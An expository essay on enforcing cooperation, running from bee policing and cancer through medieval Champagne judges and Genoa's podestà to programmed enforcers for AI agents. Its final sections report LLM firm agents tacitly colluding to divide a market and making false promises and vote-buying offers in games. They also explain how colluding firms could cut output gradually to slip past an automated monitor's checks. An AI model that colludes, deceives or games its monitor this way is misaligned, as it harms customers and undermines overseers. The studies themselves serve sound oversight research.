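Other insects can evade policing. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape destruction, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay in the nests of unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who polices them.

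Enforcement can also prevent defection instead of punishing it. A female larva would often spread more copies of her genes by becoming a queen. In a honeybee colony with ten fathers, theory predicts that 56% of female larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because workers control how much food each larva gets. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so workers can't ration their food. Up to 20% of female larvae become queens, the share predicted for colonies with one father, and the workers soon kill the surplus queens.

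### Cancer in a body of near-identical cells

The formula for unpoliced colonies predicts no egg-laying workers when r is 1. Among the cells of an animal's body, r is close to 1 because they all descend from one fertilised egg. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the animal's eggs or sperm carry its genes, so its genes do best when it serves the body. Hobbes's claim that bees' private good is the same as their common good therefore describes these cells better than it describes bees.

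But copying DNA introduces errors, and some make a cell divide when it should not. Its descendants can outnumber their neighbours, although the line usually dies with the animal. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis et al., 2015) describes cancer as cheating in the cooperation that makes a body possible. *Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five forms of this cheating: cancer cells multiply without restraint, fail to die when they should, stop doing their specialised work, take more than their share of resources and damage their surroundings. In advanced cancers, cells may start cooperating again, for instance by producing growth factors that help the whole tumour, but this is collusion because it harms the body.

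Laying eggs is a best reply for a worker bee because her sons can carry her genes into later generations. Cancer is not a best reply in this sense, since a tumour normally dies with its host. It arises because alignment decays as cells copy themselves, and a body can either slow the decay or remove the cells that have changed.

Long-lived animals do a good deal to prevent mutations. *From mice to humans* (2026) describes a comparison of 16 mammal species, which found that long-lived species accumulate far fewer mutations per year in the cells of the colon than short-lived ones, so the total at the end of life is similar across species. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses evidence that unusually good DNA repair is a major reason bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. Each cell also has internal safeguards, such as the gene TP53, which can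 stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to die. Elephants have about 20 copies of this gene.

### Immune cells as police

Immune cells are the body's specialised police. Nearly every cell displays on its surface fragments of the proteins it makes, held by molecules called MHC class I. T cells inspect these fragments and can kill a cell that displays something foreign, including the product of a mutated gene. A cancer cell may evade T cells by displaying no fragments, but other immune cells attack cells that lack MHC class I. Cells are roughly like programs that have to publish their code, except that the immune cells inspecting them can also kill them.

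Experiments on mice suggest that this policing matters. According to *Immune surveillance as a pharmacological target in the early stages of cancer* (2025), mice that lack lymphocytes (the family of cells that includes T cells) or an important immune signal develop over 60% more spontaneous tumours. People with weakened immune systems also have a higher risk of cancer. In *Tumor suppressor genotype influences the extent and mode of immunosurveillance* (2026), researchers started lung tumours in mice, and some of the tumours carried foreign markers. The marked tumours grew less, and those with the strongest marker grew least. But T cells can act only on what they recognise. *No evidence of immunosurveillance in mutation-hotspot-driven clonal hematopoiesis* (2026) found no sign that the immune system holds back certain mutant lines of blood cells.

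If all cells carried the same risk, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. Peto's paradox is the apparent absence of this pattern. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero et al., 2022) seemed to confirm the paradox with records of 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species, but two comparisons of more species have since contradicted it. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (Compton, Mellon et al., 2025) used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species and found more cancer in heavier animals, though only after accounting for the length of pregnancy. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker et al., 2025) found the same pattern in 263 species with a different statistical method.

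Butler and his co-authors also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly have less cancer than others of the same size. They estimate that this history cut the expected prevalence of malignant tumours by 56% in the Asian elephant, to the level of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. The estimated reduction was only 12% for a fruit bat less than 1/30,000 of the elephant's size. *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors* (2025) finds the effect in malignant tumours but not in benign ones, so natural selection appears to have strengthened defences mainly against the defections that do the most harm.

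*Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025) warns that some trends in these comparisons could have changed direction if researchers had examined different numbers of animals from each species. The comparisons also don't show how much of the protection comes from immune cells. The nearest equivalent to the bee comparison is a preprint on 216 mammal species, *Immune-cancer analyses across mammals* (Kapsetaki, Seyedi and colleagues, 2025). Among the blood measures it tested, only the concentration of platelets, which help blood to clot, was associated with cancer prevalence. Species with more lymphocytes did not have less cancer. Counting immune cells is a poor way to measure policing, but so far the evidence that enforcement explains differences between species is much stronger for bees and wasps than for animal bodies.

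### Two kinds of police

Honeybee workers police one another without any authority above them. In six of the ten species that Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared, the queen also destroys workers' eggs, but in honeybees only the workers do this. This form of peer punishment has lasted for millions of years. It avoids the problems of peer punishment in laboratory experiments because it takes little effort and benefits the enforcer's genes. The immune system is closer to pool punishment, because the body feeds its immune cells whether or not there is anything to fight, and the other cells cannot stop contributing.

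A separate police force can itself cause harm. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the healthy cells that produce insulin. Immune cells can also become cancerous, as they do in lymphoma. The body limits attacks on its own cells by testing new T cells in the thymus, an organ in the chest, and killing most of those that react strongly to its own proteins. Immune cells also gain nothing by harming the animal they protect, since their genes reach the next generation only through that animal.

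Tegmark gives the immune system as an example of the benefits of ceding power to a higher level, but cells never agreed to this arrangement, and worker bees never agreed to let others eat their eggs. Natural selection produced both forms of policing among relatives. Wenseleers and Ratnieks think high relatedness was probably necessary for insects to evolve workers, and that policing became the main restraint only later. Strangers who want an enforcer lack the shared interest that relatives have, and they have to find someone who will not use the position to exploit them.

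## What kept medieval judges and governors honest

Medieval merchants and townspeople often had to rely on enforcers who were strangers, and economists have studied two cases closely. At the Champagne fairs in north-eastern France, judges ruled on disputes with merchants who might already have left, and they had no force to use against those who had. In Genoa, rival clans let an outsider govern the city for a year at a time, and he brought soldiers who might have helped him stay in power.

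### A judge with no force

The Champagne fairs were the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later, and a buyer who received poor cloth might never see the seller again. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) ask how a judge could help if nobody could force the seller to pay.

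Their model starts from the hardest case, in which traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a partner's past. Reciprocity and contagion both fail, so constant cheating is the only equilibrium outcome. If traders knew each other's records, each new partner could punish anyone who cheated in the last round, and honesty would be an equilibrium for patient traders. The judge provides this information for a fee.

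Subtracting 1 from the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and halving the results gives the form that the model uses. Two honest traders get 1 each, two cheats get 0, and a trader who cheats an honest partner gets T = 2 while the victim loses 0.5. Each round has six steps:

1. **Query.** Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
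2. **Trade.** Each chooses to be honest or to cheat.
3. **Appeal.** A trader who made a query can take a complaint to the judge, at a cost of C.
4. **Judgment.** The judge discovers the truth and awards J to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. **Payment.** The loser pays or refuses.
6. **Record.** The judge keeps a permanent list of unpaid judgments.

In the honest equilibrium, traders make a query every round and trade honestly if both have asked and neither is on the list. They cheat, or refuse to deal with, anyone else. Victims appeal, and losers pay. For this to be an equilibrium, four conditions must hold:

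- Losers must prefer paying to refusing. Paying costs f(J), which can be more than the J that the victim receives, because turning distant property into money wastes some of it. Refusing costs all future honest trade, which is worth 1 − Q a round. The loser therefore pays if f(J) is at most (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).
- Victims must find it worthwhile to appeal, so J must be at least C.
- Cheating and then paying must not beat honesty. It brings T − f(J) instead of 1, so f(J) must be at least T − 1.
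- Queries must be worth buying. A trader who skips one earns nothing that round, so Q can be at most 1.

The first and third conditions together give

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ T − 1.

A judge who can't use force has to keep fines below a ceiling. At Q = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, the judgment must cost the loser at least 1, because otherwise cheating is profitable even after the fine. It must also cost no more than 1.5, or the loser will leave for good, and victims who foresee this won't appeal.

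The system can work even under bad conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is wasted. Honesty is still an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.9.

Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every query shows that the partner has a clean record. Traders still pay for queries because their partners would cheat them if they didn't. The query fee therefore works like pool punishment with a fine for those who don't pay. Being cheated is the fine, and partners are willing to impose it because they profit from it. The fee also gives the judge an income when there are no disputes.

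### What the judge could sell

Up to this point, the judge is honest because the model includes no dishonest actions for him to take. Milgrom and colleagues then let him demand a bribe from an innocent trader by threatening to falsely report that the trader has an unpaid judgment. They assume that he will carry out the threat if the trader doesn't pay.

Suppose traders expect that anyone who pays once will face a new demand every round, large enough to take all the profit. A trader who pays has no future worth protecting, so he may as well cheat his current partner. That brings him at most T − Q, less the bribe. A trader who refuses loses this round's trade but keeps all later ones. Refusing is better, however small the bribe, if

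(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − Q.

A judge who expects a refusal would only lose his fee by making the threat, so he doesn't make it. Since Q is below 1, this condition is stricter than the one for honest trade. These are the discount factors that each requires when T = 2 and appeals are cheap:

| Price of a query (Q) | Honest trade with an honest judge | Honest trade and refusal of bribes |
|---|---|---|
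| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

A cheat who has not paid a judgment can offer the judge a more tempting bribe. If the judge hides the record, the cheat can defraud another partner and share a profit of up to T − Q with the judge. The victim would learn that he had been cheated but not that the judge had lied, because a first offence would look exactly the same. Milgrom and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of bribery to deter and leave it unsolved. A verifier who sells false certificates about computer programs presents the same problem.

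### Who really ran the fairs

Historians have challenged the story behind the model. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts at the fairs. In *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), a column republished on the website Naked Capitalism, Ogilvie writes that the fairs had no private judges and that their public institutions included a dedicated law court. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, adds that some researchers doubt whether medieval merchants ever had a uniform legal code.

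Milgrom and colleagues had conceded part of this. They write that the local lord could appoint the judges, that the fairs controlled who entered, and that officials jailed cheats they caught. They add that merchants did not have to make a query before each contract, because admission to the fair already implied a clean record.

The objection refutes the claim that the fairs flourished without a state. It weakens the analysis of incentives less, because even a prince's court had little power over a merchant who had gone home, unless he wanted to come back. But if a public court can jail people, the question becomes what keeps the prince honest, rather than the judge. A prince who taxes trade has a reason to protect it, and merchants can go elsewhere if he doesn't. According to Ogilvie, merchants did leave. The fairs flourished while rulers offered their services to everyone, and declined when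 rulers reserved those services for privileged groups. Evidently the threat of losing trade did not stop those rulers from driving it away.

Milgrom and colleagues think states eventually replaced such systems because using force against cheats costs less than keeping merchants informed about them. If a court can seize a cheat's property, merchants no longer have to pay to learn about every partner.

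### Genoa hires a governor

In *Building a State* (2006), the economic historian Avner Greif describes how Genoa tried to contain the force held by private citizens. Elected consuls governed the city from about 1099, but two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the ships and fighters. Foreign rulers granted trading privileges, such as ports and lower customs duties, to cities whose navies they respected. The clans had to sail together to win many of these privileges.

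Each new privilege also made Genoa more valuable to a clan that seized control of it, so both clans would have had to spend more on deterring each other. Greif argues that they therefore passed up privileges that could have made both of them richer. A single clan dominated Pisa, which had at most 60% of Genoa's population, but by 1154 Pisa had privileges from Byzantium to Spain, far more than Genoa had. When the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened Genoa that year, its clans began to cooperate. By 1164 the threat had faded and privileges had made the city more valuable, and the clans went to war with each other.

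Thirty years later, another emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part and threatened to set up a rival commune. The emperor's agent then proposed that a podestà, an official from outside the city, should govern Genoa. The first podestà died during the campaign, and the Genoese appointed the next without consulting the emperor. They kept hiring podestàs, usually for a year, to serve as military commander, judge and administrator.

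Historians disagree about how the podestà kept the peace. Vito Vitale thought he was a professional administrator and that the clans kept the peace because they gained from cooperating. Heers credited the podestà's soldiers. Greif objects that the same gains had not prevented war under the consuls, and that a man strong enough to subdue the clans could have made himself dictator. He argues that the podestà was too weak to rule but strong enough to tip a fight between two evenly matched clans.

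Suppose, for illustration, that each clan has 1,000 fighters, the podestà has 400, and each side's chance of winning is its share of all the fighters. A clan that attacks gains G if it wins and loses 10 if it fails.

| Who fights | Attacking clan's chance of winning | Attacking pays if G is above |
|---|---|---|
| The two clans alone | 50% | 10 |
| The podestà joins the defenders | 42% | 14 |
| The podestà joins the attackers | 58% | 7.1 |

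If G is 12, a clan will attack when there is no podestà and keep the peace when it expects him to help the defenders. If the podestà tried to seize the city and both clans resisted, he would have only a one in six chance of succeeding.

An ambitious clan could promise the podestà a fortune for his help, but after winning it would pay him no more than it would cost to drive him out. If that cost is 3 and his salary is 10, the clan cannot credibly offer him more than 3, so he does better to keep his job. His military weakness also protects the city here, because a clan would have to keep a bigger promise to a podestà with a large army. The Genoese also made his pay conditional on no clan dominating the city when his term ended.

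The podestà fights an attacker only if the defending clan also fights, since he would probably lose alone. The defending clan fights because he will stay out if it doesn't. Their situation resembles a stag hunt, and the peace depends on each expecting the other to fight. A clan that accepts the arrangement gives up its chance of ruling Genoa, but it can help win new privileges with less fear that its rival will use the gains to attack.

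### Keeping the podestà a stranger

A clan could also win over a podestà through friendship, marriage or business, without relying on promises. The city's rules were meant to prevent this. A council drawn from different parts of the city chose the podestà, and his predecessor supervised the selection. He and his close relatives could not socialise with Genoese, marry there, buy property or do business. Each clan dominated its own part of the city, so he moved from quarter to quarter until the Genoese built him a residence. After his term, he and his soldiers had to leave and stay away for several years.

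Before leaving Genoa, the podestà had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and pay any fines they imposed. He also had a reputation to protect, because many other Italian cities hired podestàs. Genoa had to protect its own reputation, since it would have struggled to recruit good candidates if it had cheated earlier podestàs. Officials read out his contract before the assembly of his home city, which made it harder for Genoa to break its promise quietly.

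Pisa had a podestà too, but did not use the office to balance its clans. The first podestà was a count who served the emperor from 1190 to 1199. The city's dominant clan, the Visconti, then took control of the office, and Pisa appointed outsiders only after a war in 1237.

Genoa's podestà system lasted for about 150 years, and no podestà tried to seize power. Long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3% between 1160 and 1191. By 1314, it was more than 46 times its level in 1160. The podestà was not responsible for all of this growth, since the faster period includes three years before he arrived and probably some recovery from civil war. Greif built his model to explain Genoa's history, so its close match with Genoa's rules is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about another city would be.

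Greif thinks the arrangement undermined itself. The podestà kept the clans from fighting but had no reason to disarm them, because a weak podestà could decide the outcome of a fight only if the clans were similarly strong. The clans kept building fortifications and recruiting followers, and their vendettas were so violent that some killings took place in churches. Trade also enriched families outside the clans, who formed armed factions of their own.

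Meanwhile, prosperity made the city a bigger prize, but the penalty for a failed rebellion did not grow with it. In the example, a clan attacks despite the podestà once G exceeds 14, or 10 if the defending clan shrinks to 600 fighters. A larger army for the podestà would raise these thresholds, but it would also make him a more dangerous partner for an ambitious clan. In 1311, Genoa submitted to the king of Germany to try to restore order, and after 1339 the podestà system no longer worked at all. Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next 200 years.

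### Who guards the guards

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) argues that a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself. People who design institutions usually check only the legal strategies, but the players are in what he calls the true game, which includes every feasible move, legal or not. For example, a candidate may have nothing to gain from changing any lawful part of a campaign but a lot to gain from stuffing the ballot boxes.

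This disagreement is partly about words, since an equilibrium of the true game is self-enforcing in the usual sense. But the warning applies directly to the Champagne model. In the first version, the judge is reliable because he has no illegal moves. In the second, he has one, but there is an equilibrium in which he doesn't use it. Nobody knows whether honest trade would survive if he could also hide a cheat's record.

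Hurwicz suggests several ways to avoid an endless chain in which every guard needs another guard. Some people follow the rules for ethical reasons and have the standing to make others follow them, and well-run societies try to pick their judges and rulers from among them. Voters can watch the highest officials while those officials watch everyone else. Officials' ambition can also help. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and shared them with their supervisors, who shared with theirs. Higher judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their own careers.

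Guards can also watch each other in a circle. The first guards the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Hurwicz assumes that each guard keeps the one he watches honest. But all three could agree to share the treasure, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't protect against players who change strategy together. In Genoa the clans and the podestà watched one another, and the rules about marriage, property and residence were meant to keep any two of them from joining forces.

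### When a specialist does better than the community

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, ask when a group whose members can punish defectors by withdrawing cooperation should appoint an enforcer. Their enforcer loses something each time it punishes and, like everyone else, benefits when others cooperate.

Suppose there are five people, and a person who cooperates for a round loses 6 and gives each of the others 3. If one defection ends cooperation for good, cooperating is an equilibrium when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Now let δ be only 0.4, and make one of the five an enforcer who doesn't have to contribute. The enforcer receives 12 a round from the other four, so future cooperation is worth 12 × 0.4/0.6 = 8 to the enforcer. If the others will stop cooperating when a defector goes unpunished, the enforcer will spend up to 8 on punishing one. If each unit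 spent does 0.75 of harm, the defector loses the 6 that defecting saved, so cooperation is an equilibrium again.

Adding a community punishment, in which everyone stops cooperating for one round after a defection, would reduce the total deterrent from 6 to 3.6. The defector would lose a further 1.2, but the future would then be worth only 3.2 to the enforcer, who would do at most 2.4 of harm.

This is why Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that, when enforcers are effective enough, it is best for the enforcer alone to punish a defector once and for everyone to resume cooperating immediately. When enforcers are less effective, it works best to combine their punishments with community measures, such as excluding defectors or making them contribute extra for a round. At least in this model, the traders of Champagne had good reason to rely on boycotts where their judges could not reach.

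An enforcer also makes cooperation less vulnerable to mistakes, because cooperation ends only if someone slips and the enforcer fails to respond. If each member of a group of a thousand slips once in a thousand rounds, cooperation collapses almost at once without an enforcer, but an enforcer who overlooks one mistake in a thousand makes it last about a thousand rounds on average.

The community still has to discipline an enforcer who shirks. When there are several enforcers, the others can punish the one who fails, and in a hierarchy each level can discipline the one below. But only the community can discipline the people at the top, who do their job because they expect cooperation to collapse if they don't. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this collapse to citizens losing trust in the law. The subjects would be tempted to forgive the enforcer and start again, because carrying out the threat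 means giving up cooperation with one another.

The threat of losing future cooperation also works better against lazy enforcers than greedy ones. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention that enforcers might use their power to rob people, but treat this as similar to choosing the wrong level of punishment. In the example, the enforcer values future cooperation at 8, so one who could seize 20 today would take it and let cooperation collapse. Limiting what an enforcer can seize therefore matters as much as giving the enforcer a stake in the future. Genoa limited seizures by hiring a podestà with a small army.

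### Resisting a ruler together

Subjects who want to remove a ruler have to act together. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats this as a coordination problem, made harder by differences among citizens that they can't easily overcome by themselves. He argues that limits on government last only if officials have an interest in respecting them.

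Suppose a ruler can take 3 from each of two groups. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If the ruler robs both, a group that expects the other to resist should do the same, since it then loses 1 instead of 3. A group that resists alone loses 4. This is a stag hunt, and the groups may solve it if they trust each other. But if the ruler robs only one group, the other loses nothing by not resisting and would lose 1 by helping. It has a reason to help only if it expects to be the next victim or to need the same help later. A ruler who shares some of the loot with the favoured group makes resistance even less likely.

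Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn extend the argument to administrators, who have to coordinate to refuse an unlawful order. They suggest that human rights laws can help if everyone knows them and knows that others do too, because each official can then better predict what the rest will do. Genoa's rules about the podestà may have helped in the same way, because everyone could see whether he had married into a clan or stayed past the end of his term, even if they disagreed about whether he was abusing his power.

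Coordination is easier for people who already belong to the same organisation. Genoa could not repay its debts after Venice defeated it in 1381, and it handed control of various taxes to its creditors. The creditors formed the Bank of San Giorgio, which let them decide together how to respond if anyone violated their rights. Fighting over the government continued, but Machiavelli observed, in a history published in 1532 after his death, that whoever won had to respect the bank, because it had arms, money and influence and could start a dangerous rebellion.

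## AI agents under an enforcer that the designer supplies

Genoa needed strict rules to keep its podestà from taking sides. The designer of a group of AI agents can instead write the enforcer as a program, which has no family ties, can't be bribed and can do only what its code allows. Hurwicz's problem then shifts to the designer, who still decides what counts as an offence. Researchers have tried such enforcers on agents that learn by trial and error and, more recently, on language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions.

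### A sovereign and a contract for learning agents

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) follows Hobbes's story almost literally. Four agents share a board of 16 squares. On its turn, an agent moves to a neighbouring square, claims it, and earns a point for every square it owns. If the square belongs to another agent, the invader gets a bonus of 10 points and the owner loses 25. Agents that learned only from their own rewards kept invading one another, and their scores improved slowly and erratically.

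Long then added three mechanisms at once. Each agent learned from the others' experiences as if they were its own. The agents voted regularly on whether to defer to a sovereign, and if more than half voted to defer, all four had to stay where they were and farm until the next vote. A successful vote also earned every agent a bonus. In three runs, invasions fell to almost none.

The result provides little evidence about Hobbes's argument for punishment, because this sovereign never punishes an invader. It makes invasion impossible and gives agents a bonus for accepting that restriction. The only penalty falls on agents that vote for a sovereign when too few others do. Agents in the comparison group could also receive the bonus, but the program did not let them learn from it. Long also played trained cooperators against trained defectors to identify the type of game. Two-thirds of the 15 trials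 produced a stag hunt, so cooperation was often already an equilibrium.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents change their own incentives by contract:

1. One agent proposes a rule that moves reward from one agent to another, depending on what they do.
2. Every other agent accepts or rejects it. A single rejection leaves the original game in place.
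3. If all accept, each agent can still do what it likes, but the program adds the transfers to their rewards.

Suppose two agents in the usual prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator pays the victim 2.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any transfer above 2 has this effect. Unlike a fine, a transfer also compensates the victim, so neither player has to fear cooperating alone.

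Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see everything that happens and can write detailed enough contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest total reward. In one of their test games, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent that wants apples can give another agent some of its reward for cleaning. They report that agents trained with their method did about as well as, or better than, a single controller running all of the agents.

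The gains need not be shared fairly. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that rejects the contract falls back to mutual defection and a payoff of 1. The proposer can therefore also demand a signing fee of 2, which leaves the proposer with 5 and the other agent with 1. The design also provides no method for enforcing a contract outside the program. Within the program, no agent can break a contract, because the transfer is part of the reward the agent is trying to maximise.

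### Two firms divide a market

A designer may also want an enforcer to stop agents from cooperating. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied two firms that sell the same two products. Each firm has a language model that decides how much of each product to make. This is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and a product's price falls as their combined output rises. The study builds on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran the firms. When each firm could make a different product more cheaply, the firms divided the market in all ten runs, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude.

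Lin's figures show why. The price of each product is $100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its cheaper product is its rival's dearer one. These are the results for one round:

| | Prices | Profit of each firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete (Nash equilibrium of one round) | $63 and $63 | $1,444 | $2,689 |
| Each makes 60 units of its cheaper product only | $70 and $70 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
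| One divides, and the other also sells 20 units of the rival's product | $70 and $60 | $1,200 and $2,000 | $2,500 |

The last column is the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2,000, R = 1,800, P = 1,444 and S = 1,200. If they use grim trigger, they can sustain the division when δ is at least 0.36.

Dividing the market is cooperation if the group is only the two firms, but it is collusion if the group includes their customers, because the firms together gain $711 a round while the customers lose $889. Here, an enforcer that breaks up cooperation between the agents increases the combined welfare of the firms and customers.

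A high rate of cooperation is therefore a poor measure of success. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) makes the same point about manipulation. It simulates 80 agents that follow a formula while a language model chooses messages to influence them. Without restrictions on the messages, 87% of agents cooperated. When rules banned frightening or misleading messages and limited how strongly messages could influence agents, 77% cooperated. The restricted version still scored higher on an index that multiplies cooperation by autonomy, integrity and fairness, partly because autonomy is defined to fall whenever influence rises.

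### Published rules and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes in 90 runs each. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. In the first regime, the agents had instructions only to maximise their firm's long-run profit. In the second, their prompts also included a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production, and a warning that someone might be monitoring their decisions. The third regime had an enforcer.

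Before the first round, the enforcer publishes a rule graph, a list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended, and there are also paths back to good standing. Two programs apply the graph:

- The **Oracle** looks for violations by formula, without using a language model. It checks whether both firms change output sharply in the same direction, whether their outputs stay unusually similar, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm concentrates on one product.
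- The **Controller** carries out the sanctions. It can make only the moves in the published graph, and it records each one in a log that nobody can alter later. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm must produce nothing for several rounds. Two clean rounds earn a credit that can reduce a fine by one level.

Every round, each firm also receives a notice of its own status, its rival's status, and what it has to do to recover.

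Defecting here means colluding, and as in the prisoner's dilemma, the expected fine must be at least as large as the gain from defecting. With Lin's figures, each firm earns $356 more per round by dividing the market than by competing. The lowest fine is $630 on a profit of $1,800, so it deters collusion if the chance of paying it in each round is at least 56%. For the highest fine, a 20% chance is enough.

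| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the mean level of collusion in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the level for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition (3.60) than without it (2.93). The prohibition carried no penalty, so a firm that cares only about profit had no reason to comply.

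The rules did not fully deter the agents from offending. The enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 enforced runs. Across all 90, it issued 303 warnings, 12 suspensions and 427 fines, an average of almost five fines per run. The Controller refused another 244 suspensions because the firm had not offended in enough consecutive rounds.

### The evidence that the designer chose

The most serious weakness is that the enforcer and the researchers judge collusion by the same measures, namely how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product. Firms also received notices to diversify, so a low collusion score may only mean that the firms learned to look competitive.

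Firms could do that without lowering prices. In Lin's market, competing firms put 64% of their output into their cheaper product. If both cut production by 18% in the same proportions, each would earn $1,582 instead of $1,444, and customers would pay $70, as they do when the firms divide the market completely. Specialisation and market shares would be the same as under competition, so the researchers' scale would record no collusion. If the firms made the cut gradually, none of the Oracle's four checks would detect it either. The fall in profits under enforcement suggests that the firms didn't do this extensively, but fines also lower profits, and the main results do not include prices.

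An enforcer that treats specialisation as a sign of collusion can also punish innocent firms. If each firm's more expensive product cost $70 to make instead of $50, competing firms would each sell only their cheaper product, even without colluding. This would count as a violation under the rules, and a firm could not earn relief, because relief requires that neither firm dominate a product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could set sensible thresholds because they knew the firms' costs, but a real regulator usually doesn't know them.

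They write that they chose thresholds to keep false alarms low, but they do not report how many false alarms occurred. About 43 of the enforced runs ended with only mild collusion, and the enforcer had acted in at least 34 of these. It may have reduced collusion in those runs, or it may have warned and fined firms that were competing. Because wrongful fines weaken the deterrent, it would help to test the Oracle on two simple programs that play the competitive equilibrium and see whether it punishes them.

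The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices. Firms under the written prohibition saw the same text every round, while firms under the enforcer got updates on their conduct and advice on how to improve it. A fourth regime with notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

The published graph and log restrain the enforcer, since anyone can check that it followed its own rules, but they restrain the designer much less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of the rules in preliminary runs and kept one that reduced severe collusion, then started fresh runs for the comparison. That is reasonable practice, but a designer who wanted to favour one firm could tune the thresholds the same way and publish them just as openly.

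### Managers, wages and elections

A language-model agent acting as the enforcer has interests of its own, or at least instructions to pursue some. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 20 tokens each in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, and told each to maximise its own earnings. They tested six models, most of them already outdated when the experiments ran in June 2026. They then added communication, a manager, wages for the manager, less visible punishment and elections to the game.

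The manager sees what each worker contributes, while the workers see only the total. Every round, the manager can spend up to ten tokens on punishment and ten on rewards, and each token lowers or raises the target's earnings by three. A worker who contributes nothing gains 13.6 tokens, so five tokens of punishment are enough to deter one free rider. The full punishment budget can deter two, but if it is split evenly among four free riders, each loses only 7.5 tokens, which is too few to deter them.

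| Model | Mean contribution, no communication | Mean contribution, with communication | Private deal offers, unpaid manager → paid manager | False promises, public punishment → anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 → 23.8 | 0% → 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 → 0 | 0% → 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 18.5 | 0 → 7.2 | 4.2% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 0 → 4.2 | 0% → 0% |
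| Grok 3 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 0 → 1.4 | 0% → 4.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 0 | 5.7 | 12.0 → 26.0 | 21.4% → 21.7% |

Contributions are out of 20 and come from groups that have no manager and whose members all use the same model. Deal offers, which trade votes for rewards, are counted per 100 agent turns.

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation. They report that Grok cooperated 16% of the time without communication or a manager, 95% with communication alone, and 100% with both communication and a manager that could punish it. The manager therefore accounts for little of the increase. With communication, Qwen cooperated 62% of the time without a manager and between 56% and 76% of the time with one, depending on how the manager got the job.

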